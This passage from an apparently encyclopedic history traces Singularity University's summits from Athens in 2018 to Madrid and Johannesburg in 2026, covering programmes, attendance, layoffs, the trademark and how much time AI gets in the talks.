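No session title in the Athens summit's programme mentions the technological singularity, although Neos Kosmos said the summit would focus on Kurzweil's theory of it. The brochure (SingularityU Greece Summit, 2018) lists about 820 minutes of talks and discussion. Vivienne Ming, a neuroscientist and entrepreneur, had 45 minutes on the state of AI, and the roboticist Nikolaos Mavridis had 20 on robots and people. With a ten-minute jazz performance about AI, these sessions took up 75 minutes, or 9 per cent of the total.

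The Institute's last Summit was only slightly more focused on AI. Three of its sixteen sessions had AI or the singularity in their titles, while three of the 23 in Athens were on AI or robots. Titles also understate how much SU's speakers said about AI. David Roberts's talk was on disruption, but he predicted that phones would be smarter than people within 20 years and advised companies to add AI to their products, as manufacturers had once added electricity to the hand drill.

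The speakers differed more in what they thought AI would do. In 2012 Muehlhauser argued that an advanced AI would probably not suit humanity's goals unless researchers first solved some difficult mathematics. According to the organisers' summary, Roberts went on to imagine assistants with a sense of humour, although the problem Muehlhauser described would be urgent if Roberts was right about phones.

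Ming came closest to the Institute's subject. She began by saying that AI might be the greatest innovation in history, or might turn people into paper clips or gods, and that it was hard to know which. The paper clips come from Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make them uses up everything else, including people. But Ming compared the way people treat AI to stories of angels and demons, and spent most of the talk on present systems. She explained that they can learn prejudice from their data, and that a program can play the board game Go better than anyone without understanding it. She expected machines to become smarter than people one day, but said nobody had yet invented one that was.

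Ming saw AI as a tool and was frightened of what other people might do with it. Karnofsky had also thought that AI could remain a tool, but he was arguing the point with the Institute. Nobody on the Athens programme was there to argue the Institute's side.

The summit covered other risks of technology. Jaya Baloo, a security expert, warned that quantum computers would break current encryption and wanted manufacturers to be liable for insecure products. Alex Gladstein, of the Human Rights Foundation, described mass surveillance in China and recommended Bitcoin as a defence against centralised power. Mavridis expected the cheapest robots to cost less than the cheapest workers very soon, while Diamandis thought technology would create more jobs than it destroyed. The original Summit had given some of these subjects little time. The organisers' notes are brief, so speakers may have said more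 about advanced AI than they record.

The choice of speakers probably explains much of the contrast. The Institute had invited people who disagreed with it, including Steven Pinker, who saw no reason to expect a singularity. SU drew most of its speakers from its own faculty, its partners and Diamandis's X Prize Foundation, so the Athens summit was more like a short course than a debate. This suited the brochure's intended audience of chief executives, marketing directors and personnel managers who wanted their businesses to survive.

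AI may have received more attention at Christchurch. Colbin told Newshub before the event that AI would be a popular topic (*Silicon Valley thinktank heads to Christchurch*, 2016), and the speakers included Sagar and Neil Jacobstein, SU's co-chair for AI and robotics. But none of the speakers advertised for Budapest, Amsterdam, Christchurch or Athens came from the Institute, even though it had once expected to co-produce the Summit.

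### Criticism and the layoffs of 2019

In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation of SU that covered lost funding from Google, staff cuts and complaints about how SU had treated people. The accusations were mostly about its courses and management, not its summits. Two days after the article appeared online, SU replied in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (2018). Nail wrote that many of the accusations concerned a "predecessor organization", presumably SU's former nonprofit, and people who had since left.

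Nail agreed that Google had reduced its support for SU's best-known course and that 14 employees had lost their jobs, but said both resulted from SU having already decided to postpone and redesign the course. He added that outside audits had repeatedly found SU's employment practices compliant. He also defended SU's reputation by citing new investors and the coming summit in Sydney as evidence that SU was moving forward, and said the summit showed its "broad mission and global reach".

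The summits may also have become more important to SU's finances. In November 2019, Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* reported that SU had expanded its conferences and executive education in recent years, and that its flagship course, once free to students, now cost $30,000. The article did not report how much of SU's income came from summits.

A new round of layoffs prompted the article. Nail was leaving after eight years in charge, and SU planned to cut about 60 jobs, according to a person familiar with the matter. The same person said that many of the employees learned of this while at the second Greek summit, which ended on the day SU's executive chairman, Erik Anderson, emailed the faculty. The Greek employers' federation, SEV, had announced the summit's theme, "Vision Forward", in its notice *SingularityU Greece Summit, 11-12 November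 2019, Megaron Music Hall Athens* (2019).

SU declined to confirm the number. A spokesman said it had made the announcement to comply with American law, which requires companies with more than 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of such cuts. That requirement does not explain why SU gave notice during the summit. The claim about the timing comes from one anonymous source, although the dates fit. If it is true, SU had sent a good number of its own staff to Athens, and so contributed much more to a partner's summit than its name and a few speakers.

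Anderson told the faculty that SU would try to recruit more individual and corporate members. Bloomberg's account of the email mentions no plan to end the summits, and the South African partners soon advertised their fourth summit, planned for 2020.

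## The Summit name from 2020 to 2026

By 2026 SU's partners in Spain and South Africa were officially calling their events "Singularity Summits", the name SU had bought from the Institute. Before the pandemic the usual name was "SingularityU [Country] Summit", and only the press and the public dropped the "U".

### The pandemic and its effects

There is little public evidence of what happened to most of SU's summits between 2020 and 2023. The best evidence comes from the South African series, which began in 2017, ran every year until 2019 and had a fourth summit planned for 2020. In the Mail & Guardian's *Africa's future takes centre stage at Singularity South Africa Summit 2025* (2025), the organisers described the 2025 event as the seventh "on local soil" and mentioned one in 2024. They must therefore have held, or at least counted, only two summits from 2020 to 2023.

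The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the gap, though SU's layoffs in late 2019 may have contributed. The phrase "on local soil" also allows for an online event that the organisers did not count.

Online attendance has since become a regular part of the South African summit. The organisers sell tickets to a "metaverse", a virtual world where people can watch talks, join workshops and meet one another. For 2026 the cheapest cost 3,800 rand, about a quarter of the lowest in-person price, according to BusinessTech's *Singularity Summit returns to inspire Africa's future this October* (2026). The Spanish summit probably also had an online audience in 2025, since Singularity Spain's *Descubre la Agenda de Singularity Summit Spain 2025* marks the morning check-in as "In-Person Only".

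In February 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that a group owned by SU had held a "mostly maskless" gathering in Santa Monica, led by Diamandis, in breach of a local stay-at-home order. Dozens of people caught Covid-19. The gathering was SU's most notorious event of the pandemic, but it was not a Singularity Summit. Wikipedia's summary of the report doesn't name the group, but it was apparently Abundance360, Diamandis's invitation-only membership programme, which is now part of SU.

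Aaron Vaccaro became SU's president in 2023, and Wikipedia describes SU as relaunching its expansion abroad. The same article lists summits in Spain, South Africa, Brazil and India in 2024 and 2025. It lists none in Greece, Canada, New Zealand or Australia, where SU's partners had held summits before the pandemic. Summits in those countries may have stopped, but the list is too short to prove it.

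### Summits since 2024

The Spanish and South African summits are the only recent ones with much public information.

| Date | Summit | Place | Organiser | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | South Africa | Probably Johannesburg | SingularityU South Africa | "Sold out" |
| 12–13 November 2024 | Spain | Fundación Pablo VI, Madrid | Singularity Spain | – |
| 22–23 October 2025 | South Africa | Sandton Convention Centre, Johannesburg | Singularity South Africa | Over 1,100, plus over 1,000 online |
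| 12–13 November 2025 | Spain | Madrid | Singularity Spain | More than 400 |
| 21–22 October 2026 | South Africa | Sandton Convention Centre, Johannesburg | Singularity South Africa | More than 1,500 |
| 2026 | Spain | Probably Madrid | Singularity Spain | – |

Most of the evidence for the first Madrid summit in the table predates it. Esade (2024), a Spanish business school that sponsored the event, announced the dates and organiser, and Esade's *Singularity Summit Spain 2024* (2024) gave the venue. Wikipedia confirms that the summit went ahead. The 2025 summit is better documented because a reporter from a business news site heard Diamandis speak there. Novobrief's *Madrid hosts global exponential technology leaders at Singularity Summit Spain 2025* (2025) put attendance at more than 400 but did not give a source.

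Singularity Spain has published a full agenda for 2026, *Descubre la Agenda de Singularity Summit Spain 2026*, but it doesn't include a date or venue. Madrid is the likely location, since the programme includes a regional minister and a contest for five of the city's start-ups. It is unclear whether the event has taken place.

All the South African figures come from the organisers. They reported the 2025 attendance in Bizcommunity's *Global thought leaders converge for Singularity Summit in Sandton* (2025), which counts people in the hall and people online separately. The following May they advertised the same event as having attracted "more than 2,000 attendees", which is accurate only if it includes both groups.

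The organisers reported over 1,400 delegates on the first day of the 2026 Johannesburg summit in Bizcommunity's *Singularity Summit South Africa 2026* (2026), and a month later reported a total of more than 1,500 in PressPortal's *Singularity Summit South Africa 2026 Launches Relive Experience* (2026). The difference may be people who came only on the second day. Either figure would mean that in-person attendance had grown by more than a quarter in a year and that the summit was larger than the original Summits. The Madrid summit was about half the size of the originals.

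Attending in Johannesburg was also expensive. The lowest price for 2026 was 14,500 rand, which the organisers described as a 30 per cent discount. That implies a standard price of about 20,700 rand, up from 15,000 in 2017.

The name also covers much smaller gatherings. According to Wikipedia, 120 students of technology, computing and business attended the Indian summit. The article gives no date or attendance for the one in Brazil.

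### Who controls the name

Singularity Education Group, which trades as Singularity University, appears to control the Summit's name and let national partners use it. Gleanmark lists the company as the holder of the American trademark. That registration dates from 2010, and American registrations last ten years, so the company would have had to renew it in 2020 to keep it.

An American trademark doesn't by itself protect a name in Spain or South Africa. SU would need local rights to stop someone else from holding a Singularity Summit there, though it could control how its own partners use the name through its contracts with them. Neither SU nor its partners have published those contracts, so it isn't clear what the partners pay, how long their rights last or whether SU can veto a speaker.

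Singularity Spain is visibly close to SU. Its web pages are part of SU's site, Esade described it as an official partner, and SU supplies speakers, including Diamandis in 2025.

Mic Mann and Shayne Mann are co-chief executives of Singularity South Africa. Mann Made, the events company that organised the first South African summit, also published the organisers' report on the 2025 event. An organisation called Be Exponential Africa placed the advertisement for the 2026 summit. Any of the three could hold the licence from SU. The South African partners plan to keep using the Summit name and have announced their next summit for 20 and 21 October 2027.

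SU now often goes by "Singularity", as its graduates were already calling it in 2013. The short name causes less confusion now that the Institute has a different name.

### The Madrid programme for 2026

Sessions on AI or robots take up 36 per cent of the Madrid programme for 2026, compared with 9 per cent at the Athens summit of 2018. Excluding breaks, welcomes and closing remarks, the Madrid agenda lists thirteen sessions totalling 560 minutes, and five of them, totalling 200 minutes, are on AI or robots. This also seems to be a larger share than AI had at the Institute's last Summit.

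The change may be recent even in Madrid. The first morning of the 2025 summit had an introduction to exponential technologies, then talks on biotechnology, space and food. In 2026 the introduction remains, but the rest of the morning is mainly about AI and robots.

Aaron Frank, who teaches at SU, gives the introduction. The investor Ramez Naam then covers the current state of AI, what is coming next and how companies can profit from it. After a joint discussion, Andra Keay of Silicon Valley Robotics argues that robots shaped like people are the right kind to build. Five start-ups present their ideas for the future of cities, in fields such as transport, energy and health.

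The afternoon is about companies. Esteve Almirall, a professor at Esade, speaks on how AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) will change business strategy. Alix Rübsaam, SU's head of research, discusses how companies can use AI while staying transparent and keeping people's trust. The entrepreneur Paola Santana ends the day with an hour on "moonshots", or very ambitious projects.

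The second day, a half-day, is mostly about health but also covers AI. Adam Pantanowitz, a biomedical engineer on SU's faculty, speaks about AI and devices that connect to the brain, and the physician Habib Frost discusses robotics, sensors, AI and gene editing.

Only the last talk, "The Organizational Singularity", has "singularity" in its title. In it, Salim Ismail, SU's founding executive director, explains how companies can use new technology to grow faster and reinvent themselves. This use of "singularity" is quite different from both the intelligence explosion and the singularity that Kurzweil predicted.

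None of the session descriptions mentions AI that its makers cannot control. Rübsaam's talk on trust comes closest, but it is about how a company should use AI. The descriptions are only a sentence or two long, so speakers could have planned to say more. Still, judging by the agenda, SU has responded to the rise of AI by giving more time to its usual question of how leaders should adapt to a new technology.

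### AI at the Johannesburg summits

The organisers' report on the 2025 South African summit describes a talk by Peter Xing on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human mental work. He said experts expected major breakthroughs before 2030, and thought AGI could bring abundance but also put people out of work. He advised leaders to plan for several possible futures.

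According to the report, Xing also thought that survival and success would depend partly on "human alignment at every level of innovation". Xing may have meant "alignment" as AI researchers use it, for the problem of giving AI the right goals, which is close to what the Institute called Friendly AI. Xing may also have meant only that people should agree on what they want, and the report is too brief to tell which.

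In another talk, Ashley Anthony discussed software that improves itself, the subject the Institute was founded to study. He described programs that evolve by a digital form of natural selection, an approach inspired by Google's AlphaEvolve, and said they could outperform conventional programs within days. His example was an inexpensive app that marks exams in poorly equipped schools. He presented the method as a competitive advantage for businesses, whereas the Institute had thought self-improvement could lead to disaster. The two views don't directly conflict, because a program that finds better ways to mark exams is very different from an AI that redesigns itself until it surpasses people.

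Diamandis was more concerned with the side effects of AI when he spoke in Madrid a few weeks later. He warned about data centres' energy consumption. AI would replace low-skilled work, he expected, but also create demand for electricians and plumbers to build the data centres. He thought the main challenge for leaders would be asking AI the right questions.

By 2026 AI was the leading subject at the Johannesburg summit. ITWeb's *AI, quantum to dominate Singularity SA 2026* (2026) announced this in its headline five months before the event, and eNCA's preview, *Singularity Summit South Africa 2026* (2026), said sessions would cover the effects of AI on business, investment, skills and society. Independent coverage was brief. eNCA's short news item *Focus on artificial intelligence and growth at Singularity Summit* (2026) reported that speakers wanted Africa to build its own AI infrastructure.

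Some of the speakers had a commercial interest in that conclusion, which doesn't make them wrong but does make them unlikely to argue against it. Google Cloud, which sells computing infrastructure, sponsored the summit, and one of its vice presidents, Maureen Costello, spoke there, as she had in 2025. The organisers had also advertised a talk by the head of Cassava Technologies, which builds data centres for AI in Africa.

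The summit kept some of the breadth of the original summits. Mark Jackson, of the quantum computing company Quantinuum, urged businesses to change their encryption before quantum computers could break it, according to the organisers' own account in the Mail & Guardian, *Singularity South Africa Summit 2026 Day 2 Round up* (2026). Other speakers covered ageing, breathing exercises and the use of sound to treat cancer. PressPortal's release describes the cancer work as "remarkable" but gives no results.

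SU addresses machines smarter than people most directly under another name, at the Abundance Summit, Diamandis's annual gathering of founders, chief executives, scientists and investors. Abundance360's *Abundance Summit 2026* advertised the theme of the March 2026 meeting near Los Angeles as "the rise of superintelligence & humanoid robots". One of the meeting's online hosts wrote in Singularity's *The Abundance Summit made one thing clear* that, for the first time in four years of working on the event, the discussion had felt like it was about the present rather than the future.

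### The Institute in SU's history

In May 2026, Singularity University's website still carried the December 2012 press release, which credits the Institute with founding the Summit in 2006. The release does not mention that there had been seven Summits.

The organisers' announcements for the Johannesburg summit and the agenda for the Madrid summit mention neither the Institute nor the original conferences. Novobrief's background to the 2025 Madrid summit began with Diamandis and Kurzweil founding SU. Wikipedia's article on the company covers its purchases of two news websites, Singularity Hub and Futurism, but not its purchase of the Summit.

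The South African organisers number their summits from their own first event in 2017. They called the 2026 summit the eighth, which is also the number the Institute's next Summit would have had.
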